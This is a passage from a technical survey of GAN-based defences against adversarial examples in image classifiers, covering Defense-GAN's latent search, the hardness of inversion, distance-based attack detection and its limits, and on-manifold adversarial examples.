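Samangouei and colleagues described the likely cause, though they counted it as a strength. An attacker who wants to compute how the classifier's output depends on x has to differentiate through all L steps of the search, since each code depends on the previous one and on x. They argued that this becomes prohibitive for large L. Giving the attacker the random starting codes made little difference to the results. But making the gradient hard to compute does not remove the adversarial examples. If the search did reach an isolated nearest point, the attacker could also calculate, without retracing the search, how a small change in x would move that point, because the movement depends only on the generator's shape nearby and on the remaining error.

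Their evidence that longer loops resist attack is also weak. With 200 search steps, one MNIST classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM, compared with 94.7% with 25 steps. But for the classifier in the table of steps and restarts, accuracy on unaltered digits differed by 5.9 points between the same two settings, so the shorter search may simply have produced worse reconstructions.

The black-box results are more credible, but they do not show a consistent advantage over other defences. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the classifier's training set. When it used the same attack method and ε as the attacker, it beat Defense-GAN in four of the eight black-box combinations on MNIST and six of the eight on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, though, its accuracy fell as low as 11%, while Defense-GAN's never fell below 88%.

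### Why some generators are hard to invert

In general, no efficient method can find the nearest generated point unless widely held conjectures in computer science are false. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, studied networks of rectifier (ReLU) units, which replace negative values with 0. For a single layer, a linear program can determine whether some code produces x exactly. For a network of four layers, they proved the same question NP-complete, even if the output consists of only two numbers. The problem is hard because the pattern of active hidden units isn't known in advance. Given that pattern, one only has to solve a system of linear equations, but the number of possible patterns grows exponentially.

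*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) shows the connection between inversion and logic by building a network from a logical formula. The formula is made of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and each latent number is 1 for true or −1 for false. For every clause, the first layer has a unit that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The second layer adds these outputs. Some latent code therefore produces the output 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a method that could always invert the network could also solve the formula. Two more layers extend the argument to latent codes with arbitrary real numbers.

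Under the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast such formulas can be solved, exact inversion takes on the order of 2^k steps in the worst case, or about 10³⁰ for k = 100. A detector only has to determine whether some output lies within a given ℓ2 distance of x, but Duman Keles and Hegde proved that this also takes exponential time in the worst case, under a weaker version of the conjecture. *MixCon* (2020) had already shown that even approximate inversion of a two-layer network has no polynomial-time algorithm, under another standard assumption.

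These theorems concern worst-case networks, and a trained GAN may be much easier. They do rule out a fast, general method for certifying that the distance is large. When a search ends far from x, the defender cannot be sure the generator has no closer output.

### When gradient descent succeeds

Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, identified conditions under which the search has almost nowhere to get stuck:

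- The generator consists of fully connected rectifier layers without constant terms.
- Its weights are independent Gaussian random numbers.
- Each layer is wider than the previous one by a factor of at least a constant times the logarithm of the previous width.
- The target is an exact output G(z₀), or a sufficient number of random measurements of one.

With high probability, the error then has a downhill direction everywhere outside two small regions, one around the correct code z₀ and one around −ρz₀, where ρ is a positive number that approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. The zero code is a local maximum, so a search that starts near it moves away from it.

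The search could still get trapped near −ρz₀. To prevent this, *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (Huang, Hand and colleagues, 2018) compares the error at z with the error at −z before every step and continues from the point with the lower error. The paper proves that this version converges to the correct code from any nonzero start, up to an error that depends on the noise.

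In *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors*, Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis (2020) later removed the logarithm from the requirement on layer widths, so growth by a constant factor is enough for a fixed depth. They also proved that exact recovery of the code from a single-layer generator requires at least twice as many outputs as latent numbers. With random weights, about half of the units in a layer output 0 and provide no equation for the unknown code, so k unknowns need about 2k units. Lei and colleagues had used the same counting to invert such networks layer by layer with linear equations, when each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before.

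Real generators often have layers that are narrower than the ones before them. The one in Defense-GAN starts with a layer of 4,096 values and ends with 784 pixels. Cocola (2022), in *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors*, proved that gradient descent also works with such layers, provided that every layer is sufficiently wide compared with k. The proof still requires random weights, but Defense-GAN's generator has trained, convolutional layers and a sigmoid at its output. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) uses the theory of sparse representations to give guarantees that also cover trained networks, and its algorithms outperformed gradient descent in its experiments.

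### How much random noise projection removes

If the range were a flat k-dimensional space, projection would keep only the part of a random perturbation that lies along it, on average k/n of its squared length. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for the bent range of a random rectifier network and for a search that can actually be run. They start from a generated image G(z₀) and add Gaussian noise with an expected squared length of σ². With high probability, gradient descent with the sign check arrives at a code ẑ for which

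‖G(ẑ) − G(z₀)‖² ≤ C · (k/n) · σ²

The factor C depends on the network's depth and on the logarithms of its layer widths. The logarithms arise because a rectifier network's range is made up of many flat pieces. Any one piece captures about k/n of the noise, but the more pieces there are, the more likely the noise is to line up with one of them. There are at most about (n₁n₂…n_d)^k pieces for layers of widths n₁ to n_d. Allowing for the piece that captures the most noise multiplies the bound by roughly the logarithm of the product of the widths.

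The proof does not give useful numbers for real networks. The growth it requires from layer to layer increases with the 180th power of the depth, which is about 10⁵⁴ for two layers, ignoring constants. Heckel and colleagues call their bounds highly conservative and found that denoising worked under much milder conditions. In their experiments with random networks of 500 hidden units and 1,500 outputs, the error was proportional to σ²k/n when k was small enough.

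They also tested two trained generators on MNIST, with k = 10 and k = 20, both of them decoders from autoencoders rather than GANs. The error again grew in proportion to the noise energy. The smaller code left about half as much noise, as the theory predicts, but reproduced noise-free digits less accurately. A defender who shortens the latent code to remove more of a perturbation therefore also reproduces legitimate images less accurately.

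### Why the guarantee does not cover chosen noise

The theorem applies to noise drawn at random, which will probably have little in common with the range, but an attacker can choose the perturbation. If it is the difference between two generated images, G(z₁) − G(z₀), then adding it to G(z₀) gives another point of the range, and a perfect projection removes nothing. Heckel and colleagues make the same distinction between random and arbitrary noise when they compare their theorem with the earlier guarantee of Bora and colleagues, which allows arbitrary noise and so cannot ensure any denoising.

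For an arbitrary perturbation δ, the most that one can say in general comes from the triangle inequality. Let P(x + δ) be the exact projection of the altered image, and η the distance of the original image x from the range. The nearest generated image to x is within η + ‖δ‖ of x + δ, so the projection is at least that close as well. Hence

‖P(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ η + 2‖δ‖

Projection can nearly double a perturbation. Suppose that two parts of the range are 2 apart and that x lies on one of them. If an attacker moves x by 1.01 directly towards the other part, the image is just past the midpoint, so projection moves it the remaining 0.99 and the final image is 2 away from the original. If the two parts belong to different classes, projection causes the error.

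Black-box FGSM falls between random and fully chosen noise, because the attacker chooses the perturbation to mislead a classifier but ignores the generator. Classifier gradients measured so far overlap with a generator's tangent space only slightly more than random directions do, so projection should remove most of such a perturbation. This explains the high black-box accuracy on MNIST, but the explanation doesn't cover an attacker who also uses the generator.

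### Encoders and the cost of a search

Instead of searching for a latent code, one can train an encoder E that maps an image directly to one. Computing the reconstruction G(E(x)) then takes a single pass through both networks. Kabkab and colleagues cite two 2016 papers, one by Vincent Dumoulin and others and one by Jeff Donahue and others, that train such an encoder together with the generator. Heckel and colleagues proved that an encoder followed by a generator also reduces random noise to the order of k/n, whatever the weights, as long as the combination does not amplify its input too much. Their proof requires 32 · k · log(2n₁n₂…n_d) to be at most n. For a generator with layers of 400 and 784 units and k = 10, n would have to be at least 4,272 pixels. MNIST images have only 784, so the guarantee does not cover them.

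An encoder is not guaranteed to return the nearest code, particularly for unusual inputs. The reconstruction error of its code is still an upper bound on d(x), but it may be much too high. Gradient steps that start from the encoder's code can lower this error and may reduce the need for random restarts.

Samangouei and colleagues argued that gradient search makes Defense-GAN more robust than MagNet, which uses an autoencoder and scored between 8% and 19% under white-box FGSM on MNIST. But an attacker can easily differentiate through an encoder, so much of the gap between the two defenses may reflect how poorly the attacks handled Defense-GAN's search loop.

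The main advantage of an encoder is speed. On one graphics processor of the time, Defense-GAN's 50-step search took 0.14 seconds per image from one starting code, 0.17 seconds from ten and 0.21 seconds from twenty, because the searches run in parallel. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so 400 steps from ten codes should take about 1.4 seconds and 1,600 steps more than 5. Processing the 10,000 MNIST test images one at a time with 400 steps would then take almost four hours. Lei and colleagues reported that gradient-based inversion took much longer, averaging several minutes for a single MNIST image, possibly with several restarts. Running time evidently depends heavily on how far the search is continued.

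Gradient search over latent codes remains in use despite the computation it requires. The model-inversion attacks that Peng and colleagues analysed in 2025 use it for both DCGAN and StyleGAN, although they minimise a classifier's loss instead of the distance to a given image. *From Approximation to Emergence*, published in 2026, still uses the theorem of Bora and colleagues to present recovery by latent search. That theorem guarantees a good reconstruction if the search finds a nearly optimal code, but does not guarantee that gradient descent will find one.

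## Using the distance as an alarm

Detecting an altered input looks easier than repairing it, since the defender does not have to recover the original. The search for the nearest generated image also produces the number that a detector needs. Samangouei and colleagues proposed reporting an attack whenever

‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

where z* is the code that the search finds and θ is a threshold that the defender sets in advance. If the search is exact, the left side equals d(x)².

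### True and false alarms

The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Lowering θ raises both. A ROC curve plots one against the other for every possible θ, and the area under it (AUC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A detector with a high AUC can still be useless at low false positive rates. Suppose that a GAN never learned one style of handwriting, so that 10% of legitimate digits lie farther from its range than any attacked digit, while the other 90% lie closer than all of them. The AUC is then 0.9, but the detector catches no attacks at any false positive rate below 10%.

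### How much a perturbation adds to the distance

The squared distance from an altered image to the GAN's range is about η² + ‖δ_N‖² + 2 e·δ_N, where δ_N is the off-range part of the perturbation and e, of length η, is the gap between the original image and the nearest generated one. The detector receives only this sum, so it can detect the perturbation only if ‖δ_N‖² is large compared with how much η² varies between legitimate images, regardless of the average η².

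On MNIST, before clipping returns every pixel to the permitted range of 0 to 1, an FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 8.4 at ε = 0.3 and 2.8 at ε = 0.1. Most of an MNIST image is black and black pixels cannot get darker, so clipping may cancel up to about half of the changes.

Bora and colleagues measured an average η² of 3.9 for their MNIST generator. If η² is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, k = 100, and the perturbation behaves like a random direction, a threshold of 7.2 gives a false positive rate of 5%.

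| ε | Length before clipping | Average squared distance | Share flagged | Share flagged if clipping cancels half of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 65 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 96% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 22% | 11% |

The standard deviation of 2 is an assumption, and a larger one would lower the detection rates for the two smaller perturbations. The term 2 e·δ_N hardly matters here, because for random directions at ε = 0.1 it varies by only about 0.4. It matters more when an attacker knows the generator and can make the term negative.

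### The Defense-GAN experiment

Samangouei and colleagues computed the reconstruction error of every test image and of its FGSM version, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They drew ROC curves for different perturbation budgets ε and different numbers of search steps L and starting codes R. Detection worked best with large L and R, and R was especially important. When ε was very small, attacks were hard to detect at low false positive rates, as the arithmetic above suggests.

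R matters so much because a legitimate digit looks like an attack when its search fails. To keep false alarms rare, the defender has to raise the threshold θ above most of the errors from these failed searches.

L affects detection differently from classification. The adversarial noise that a very long search retains does little harm to detection, because the search can reproduce only the part of the perturbation that lies along the range, and the off-range part remains in the error. A defender who uses the same search for both purposes may therefore have to compromise on its length.

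The experiment's main weakness is its choice of attack. All perturbations came from FGSM on a substitute network, so the attacker used neither the real classifier nor the generator. The comparisons of L and R also used ε = 0.3, a perturbation large enough that even a mediocre generator should reveal it. The results support the distance test against one simple attack, but provide little evidence that it works against attackers who try to stay close to the range.

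### Later tests of the distance

*Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) reran the detector on MNIST, using the official Defense-GAN code, against the Carlini–Wagner attack and three other iterative attacks. Even with the best of several settings for L and R, the distance test had a much lower AUC than the paper's own detector. The comparison favours the paper's detector because it was trained on 6,000 images set aside for that purpose, while a GAN is trained only on legitimate data.

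*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) tests an attack on Defense-GAN on only 15 MNIST digits, because querying the defence took so long. The largest reconstruction error among the resulting adversarial examples was 0.0431, below the detection threshold. If this is an average over pixels, it corresponds to a squared distance of about 34, so the threshold is above 34 and would also miss typical FGSM examples at ε = 0.1, which have a squared distance of about 11 in the example above.

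Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested a variant on colour photographs as well as digits. Their generator takes a class label c along with the latent code, and they measure the distance only to images of the class that the classifier has predicted:

min over z of ‖x − G(z, c)‖²

This distance is at least as large as the distance to the generator's whole range. When an attacker disguises a 6 as a 7, it includes the difference between the 6 and the nearest generated 7, so the attack should be easier to detect than with d(x).

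The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector, and they used FGSM and two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Wang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 20%. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average true positive rate over that part of the curve. Random guessing would average 10%. The table gives the lowest and highest of these averages across the three attacks. f-AnoGAN is an earlier GAN-based detector that does not use class labels.

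| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to generated images of the predicted class | 76–81% | 9–13% |
| f-AnoGAN | 44–50% | 28–29% |
| Score from the discriminator | 93–99% | 91–95% |

On CIFAR-10 the distance detected adversarial images no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which reproduced even unaltered photographs badly. The squared distances make this plausible. Webster and colleagues found a median squared error of 0.228 per color value for a DCGAN on held-out CIFAR-10 images. If that generator's outputs run from −1 to 1, as is usual, the total squared distance for an image is about 175 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM with Wang and colleagues' setting of ε = 0.05 adds at most 7.7, or about 4%, if the perturbation is at right angles to the existing error. An increase that small is hard to detect because the distance also varies with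 a photograph's detail and contrast.

### When attacks are rare

A high detection rate is less useful when attacks are rare, because most alarms can still be false. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches every attack at a false positive rate of 5%. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are legitimate. The detector raises 100 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real.

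In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, f would have to fall to 0.1%. A rate that low is difficult even to check. Only ten of MNIST's 10,000 legitimate test images would lie above the threshold, so the estimate could easily be off by a third.

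Even when few inputs are attacks, a persistent attacker can get through. If the detector catches 90% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking the sender after the first alarm would help, but with a 5% false positive rate it would also block many ordinary users.

### Harmless inputs far from the range

A large distance shows only that the generator cannot reproduce an input well. A stray pen mark of ten white pixels on a black background can increase the squared distance by up to 10, which is more than FGSM can at ε = 0.1. An unusual but genuine handwriting style can also produce a large distance, as can a photograph of something the GAN never trained on.

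Because the distance is not specific to attacks, medical researchers have also used it to detect disease. AnoGAN, a method from 2017, searches for the generated image closest to a medical scan and treats the remaining difference between the two as a sign of disease. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers first used such GAN-based detectors to find nodules in lung scans and macular degeneration in retinal scans. These abnormalities can visibly change a large area, whereas adversarial perturbations are small by design, so success on scans does not imply success at detecting attacks.

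Because damage, bad lighting and attacks can all set off a distance alarm, it could be useful as a general monitor of input quality. A system can send every unusual image to a person without first identifying the cause. But its operators cannot treat each alarm as evidence of an attack.

### The discriminator's score

A GAN's discriminator could serve as a second alarm, and it needs no search. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) called their version Cowboy in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*. They trained GANs on unaltered images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then compared the discriminator's scores for real images and images from five attacks. Attacked images scored lower on all four datasets, and images from the attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more tended to score lowest. On SVHN, the average scores for real and attacked images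 differed even early in the GAN's training.

Theory gives little reason to expect a discriminator to give low scores to inputs far from the data. If the real and generated distributions match exactly, the best discriminator returns 0.5 for every input from either one, and training does not determine its score at points outside both. Santhanam and Grnarova show an example of a discriminator that gives high scores to regions without data. They therefore rely on experiments, for which they report score distributions but no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. Some real CIFAR-10 photographs also received low scores, often ones with patches or unnatural artefacts.

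The proposed threshold is the average score of the adversarial examples from a known attack. If those scores are spread symmetrically, about half of the examples score above the threshold and escape detection. Raising the threshold catches more of them but also flags more real images.

Cowboy also uses the discriminator to clean an image. The search minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − log D(G(z))

where σ sets the balance between matching the input and finding an output that the discriminator rates as real. Compared with Defense-GAN's search, this raised accuracy by between 0 and 13 percentage points. On MNIST, cleaning raised accuracy from 2% to 81% against projected gradient descent, but only from 2% to 15% against the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps. Both attacks are iterative, so the large difference suggests that success depends on details of how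 the attacker searches.

Wang and colleagues obtained much better detection with their discriminator than with the distance. Their score is

log D(x) + log p_D(c | x)

where p_D(c | x) is the discriminator's own estimate of the probability that x belongs to the predicted class c. The second term makes the discriminator a second classifier, which raises an alarm if it disagrees with the first. When Wang and colleagues let it relabel the attacks that they had detected on CIFAR-10, it got 82–84% right. Much of the detector's success may therefore come from attacks that fool one network and not the other, rather than from a measure of how far an image is from real data.

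An attacker who knows the classifier and the detector can attack them together. In a white-box test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues could make every image fool the classifier and escape the detector if they put no limit on the perturbation. Doing both took a larger perturbation than fooling the classifier alone.

### Reconstruction from the predicted class

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) uses a capsule network, in which a group of neurons for each class encodes attributes of the object, such as its position or slant. A second network reconstructs the image from the predicted class's group alone. If the classifier mistakes a 6 for a 1, the reconstruction should look more like a 1, and its ℓ2 distance from the input should be large. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances for unaltered validation images, which sets the false positive rate at about 5%.

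This method needs no search, and its reconstruction network learns directly to minimise the ℓ2 distance. It also does not require adversarial examples to lie far from all real images. An image that looks like an ordinary 6 could still raise the alarm if the classifier labelled it a 1.

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) tests the idea against attackers who know about the detector. Each step of its "reconstructive" attack first changes the image to increase the classifier's error, then changes it again to reduce the reconstruction error. The table gives the share of attacked images that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection when the attacker would accept any wrong class. The convolutional network in the last two columns reconstructs the image from its whole final hidden layer.

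| Data | ε | Capsule network, standard attack | Capsule network, reconstructive attack | Convolutional network, standard attack | Convolutional network, reconstructive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 51% | 76% | 34% | 90% |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 68% | 98% | 92% | 99.9% |

The standard and detector-aware attacks both use projected gradient descent. On MNIST, a detector that missed none of the standard attacks missed a large share of those designed to evade it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which is not designed to evade the detector, still escaped detection on 19% of MNIST images with the capsule network. On SVHN, even the standard attack usually escaped detection. Qin and colleagues suggest that ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of visual similarity for colour images, and they expect this to be a bigger problem on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

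Qin and colleagues also defend the capsule network by noting that many of the images it failed to detect had begun to resemble the attacker's target class, so people might label them that way too. Attacks on the convolutional networks did not show the same tendency. If people would label an image as the target class, it is no longer an adversarial example, and a detector that accepts it has not made a mistake. This is a fair objection to the undetected rates, but Qin and colleagues base it on looking at samples and do not count how many images changed class. They acknowledge that some successful attacks still looked like the original.

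Harmless corruptions also triggered this detector. On digits with added fog, the capsule network misclassified 84% of the images, and the detector flagged every error. People can still read such digits, so the alarms correctly indicated classifier errors, not attacks.

### Training on legitimate data alone

An advantage of the GAN-based detectors above is that the GAN can be trained without examples of attacks. Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, found a case where training without attacks fails. They applied t-SNE, a technique that maps data to two or three dimensions and tries to keep neighbouring points together, to a classifier's internal activations. A map learned from legitimate MNIST digits alone did not separate attacks from ordinary digits, but a map learned from legitimate digits and attacks together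 did. A likely reason is that fitting a map only to legitimate data does not reward preserving directions in which those data do not vary, and these are often the directions that would reveal an attack.

Models that estimate the probability density of images instead of a distance can give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like their training data. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and others reported that such models, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. A high-dimensional Gaussian shows how this can happen. With 3,072 independent coordinates of variance 1, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where the log-likelihood is about 1,536 greater than at a typical sample. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would accept the centre point, although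 random sampling would practically never produce anything like it.

GANs don't provide a likelihood, but distance can behave similarly. Suppose the range is approximately flat and contains the average training image. Reducing an image's contrast moves it in a straight line towards this average, so its distance to the range shrinks in proportion. At a quarter of its original contrast, a photograph of something completely unlike the training images is a quarter as far from the range and may fall below the threshold.

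Flagging unusually low values as well as unusually high ones would catch the centre of the Gaussian and some of these faded images. The likelihood result also concerns foreign images rather than small perturbations, and PixelDefend found that adversarial examples have low likelihood. A model can therefore assign low likelihood to adversarial examples and still accept foreign images.

### Why reliable detection would imply robust classification

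Many detectors have failed against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties people believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them. Some of the methods failed even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use.

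*GAT* (2019), however, reports results for ten CIFAR-10 detectors that were trained against attacks instead of measuring a distance. When the attacker targeted the detectors directly, the AUC stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 for ε = 2 and between 0.79 and 0.96 for ε = 8 (ε is presumably out of 255 brightness levels). For one detector, ten random restarts of the attack hardly changed the result. A stronger attack might lower the AUC further, so these values are upper limits on the detectors' true performance.

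Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, provides a way to judge such claims without designing a new attack. Take a detector that labels a legitimate input x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. One can turn this detector into a classifier for any input x̂ as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
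2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of that input.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of the original x. The search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. By the triangle inequality, anything the search finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly. A detector that withstands all attacks up to ε therefore yields a classifier that withstands all attacks up to ε/2.

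If distance to the range were a perfect alarm for every perturbation up to ε, a search similar to invert-and-classify would repair every perturbation up to ε/2. Tramèr also proved the converse, using a detector that rejects an input if a robust classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label.

Tramèr estimated the robust classification accuracy implied by the results of 14 published detectors by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary classification error from 100%. For 12 of them, the implied accuracy was far higher than that of the best robust classifiers of the time. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed figure was 75% for ℓ2 perturbations up to 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. For the density method of Feinman and colleagues, the implied accuracy was 43%, while the best classifier reached 36%.

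Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated the results as claims about every attack within the perturbation budget. A claim to detect FGSM alone doesn't contradict the theorem, and neither do Defense-GAN's ROC curves, which may be accurate for the attack used to produce them.

Another possible reply is that the constructed classifier would be too slow to use, since step 2 requires a difficult search. If slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, the robustness claimed for the detectors would be less surprising. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether they can, but considers it unlikely. Adversarially trained models already classify all attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, which suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. The construction needs no more data than the original detector.

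Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% accuracy for ℓ∞ perturbations up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The theorem does not extend to every kind of attack. An adversarial patch can change the pixels in a small area of an image by any amount, and its size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers. That measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

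## Adversarial examples inside the range

An attacker who knows the generator can look for adversarial examples among its outputs. Suppose some latent code z produces an image G(z) that is close to a real image x and shows the same thing, but the classifier gets G(z) wrong. Because the distance from G(z) to the range is zero, a perfect distance test does not flag the image, and a perfect projection passes it to the classifier unchanged.

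If the nearest generated image to x is a distance η away, an adversarial example inside the range must differ from x by at least η, so none exists when the perturbation budget is below η. This doesn't help a detector much, because its threshold has to be high enough to accept legitimate images that lie η from the range, and an attacker only needs to keep the adversarial example's distance from the range below that threshold.

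An adversarial example inside the range can look more normal than a real image to a detector that measures distance from the range. For Webster and colleagues' MNIST generator, the median inversion error was about four times as large for held-out real digits as for generated ones. A detector that also flagged unusually small distances could catch exact outputs of the generator, but not images that lie slightly off the range.

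### Misclassified digits that a GAN can produce

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. They concluded that seven, including Defense-GAN, relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. One warning sign was that when Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN with an attack that had no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack fooled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with a 7, so the attack should have succeeded every time.

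To test the principle behind the defence, Athalye and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on MNIST and a classifier that was 99.3% accurate. For every digit they tried, they found a generated image close to the original that the classifier got wrong. The average ℓ2 distance from the original was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for ordinary attacks on the same classifier.

This ratio, which averages 2.1, is smaller than expected if the classifier's gradient were unrelated to the range. For a 100-dimensional range in 784-dimensional space, the linear estimate would be a factor of 2.8. The average also includes the gap between each real digit and the range. MNIST classifiers may be more sensitive to changes along the range than to random ones, or the linear estimate may fail over steps this long.

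These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN because its search is imperfect and often replaces an in-range image with a slightly different one that the classifier classifies correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore gave the principle an accuracy of 0% and evaluated the actual system separately. Its accuracy fell to 55% under perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 4.0, or 0.0051 when divided by the number of pixels.

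Thus, part of the remaining accuracy came from errors in the search. A more exact search would make the distance a better measure but would also preserve in-range adversarial examples more faithfully.

### Defense-GAN under a stronger evaluation

Jalal and colleagues later reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, using the same limit on perturbation length and the same defence settings as Athalye and colleagues. With the original settings, which use a much shorter search, accuracy was 5%. Samangouei and colleagues had reported at least 96% under white-box FGSM, although those perturbations could be up to about twice as long.

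The images in this evaluation were outputs of the generator, so rejecting inputs too far from its range would not have helped, even if the distances had been computed exactly. The 55% result is less informative about detection because those adversarial images did not have to lie in the range, and a distance test might have flagged some of them.

An ℓ2 length of 4.0 is a large budget, equivalent to a typical change of 0.14 per pixel. Jalal and colleagues used a budget of 1.5 to train a robust classifier. We cannot infer from their result how accurate Defense-GAN would be at 1.5. If the GAN's representation error is close to the 2.0 that Bora and colleagues measured for their MNIST generator, few adversarial examples exactly in the GAN's range could exist within that smaller budget.

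### Why projection depends on pairs of generated images

Jalal and colleagues also showed what has to be true of a classifier for invert-and-classify to be safe. Suppose that the defence accepts only inputs within η of the range. Let x be a real image that it accepts, x′ an altered version within ε of x that it also accepts, and G(z) and G(z′) the generated images that replace them. By the triangle inequality

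‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

A successful attack therefore requires two generated images within 2η + ε of each other that the classifier labels differently. The search need not be exact, as long as it returns an image within η of the input.

Two generated images can be close together and have different labels even when neither is near a real image. Jalal and colleagues call an attacker who may choose any such pair "overpowered", because this attacker has more freedom than one who must start from a given image.

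The bound also grows quickly with representation error. With η = 2.0 and ε = 1.5, the classifier must treat all pairs of generated digits within 5.5 of each other alike, although the attacker can change the image by only 1.5. Some of these pairs may show different digits.

If the range is connected, any useful classifier must give different labels to some pairs of nearly identical images. Along a continuous path of generated images from a 3 to an 8, the label has to change somewhere, and the images just before and after the change are almost the same. However, the classifier's confidence can fall gradually near that point, so that its outputs for the two images differ only slightly.

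In an experiment on CelebA portraits, Jalal and colleagues searched for pairs of nearly identical generated faces that a gender classifier treated differently. The classifier gave different labels to 57% of the pairs that were close enough. After it was trained on such pairs, the share fell to 22%, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output distributions for the two faces fell from 2.47 to 0.08.

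The experiment limited the ℓ2 distance between the two faces to about 1.6. Twice the representation error of Bora and colleagues' CelebA generator is far larger than that, so with a generator like theirs the experiment would cover only a small part of the pairs that the guarantee requires.

### Whether the true class stays the same

A defender can object that some in-range images are not adversarial examples, because their true class has changed. For example, if an image of a 5 has been changed into a 6, a classifier that labels it 6 is correct.

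Stutz and colleagues addressed this with a formal definition. Let y be the true label of x, f the classifier, and p(y | x̃) the probability of label y given the image x̃ under the real data distribution. An altered image x̃ on the manifold is an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

For example, suppose one class contains only the number 0 and the other contains only 0.1. Changing 0 to 0.1 produces a genuine member of the other class, so the definition excludes it, however small the change is.

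Applying the definition requires knowing the true probabilities. For real images, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold of each class with a separate VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder also trained against a discriminator. Every image from the generator for the digit 5 then counts as a 5. These labels are only as reliable as the generator, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of its images are not on the true manifold.

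Researchers found on-manifold adversarial examples for letters, digits, clothing and faces. One example removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the pixels more. If the VAE-GAN was accurate enough, their distances from a local approximation of the manifold were hard to tell apart from those of unaltered test images. This is direct evidence that distance cannot reliably expose on-manifold examples.

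When the attacker had to find the examples on a different network, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST could fall from 80% or more to 10% or less, for both ordinary and on-manifold attacks. On-manifold examples are therefore mainly a threat when the attacker has access to the classifier.

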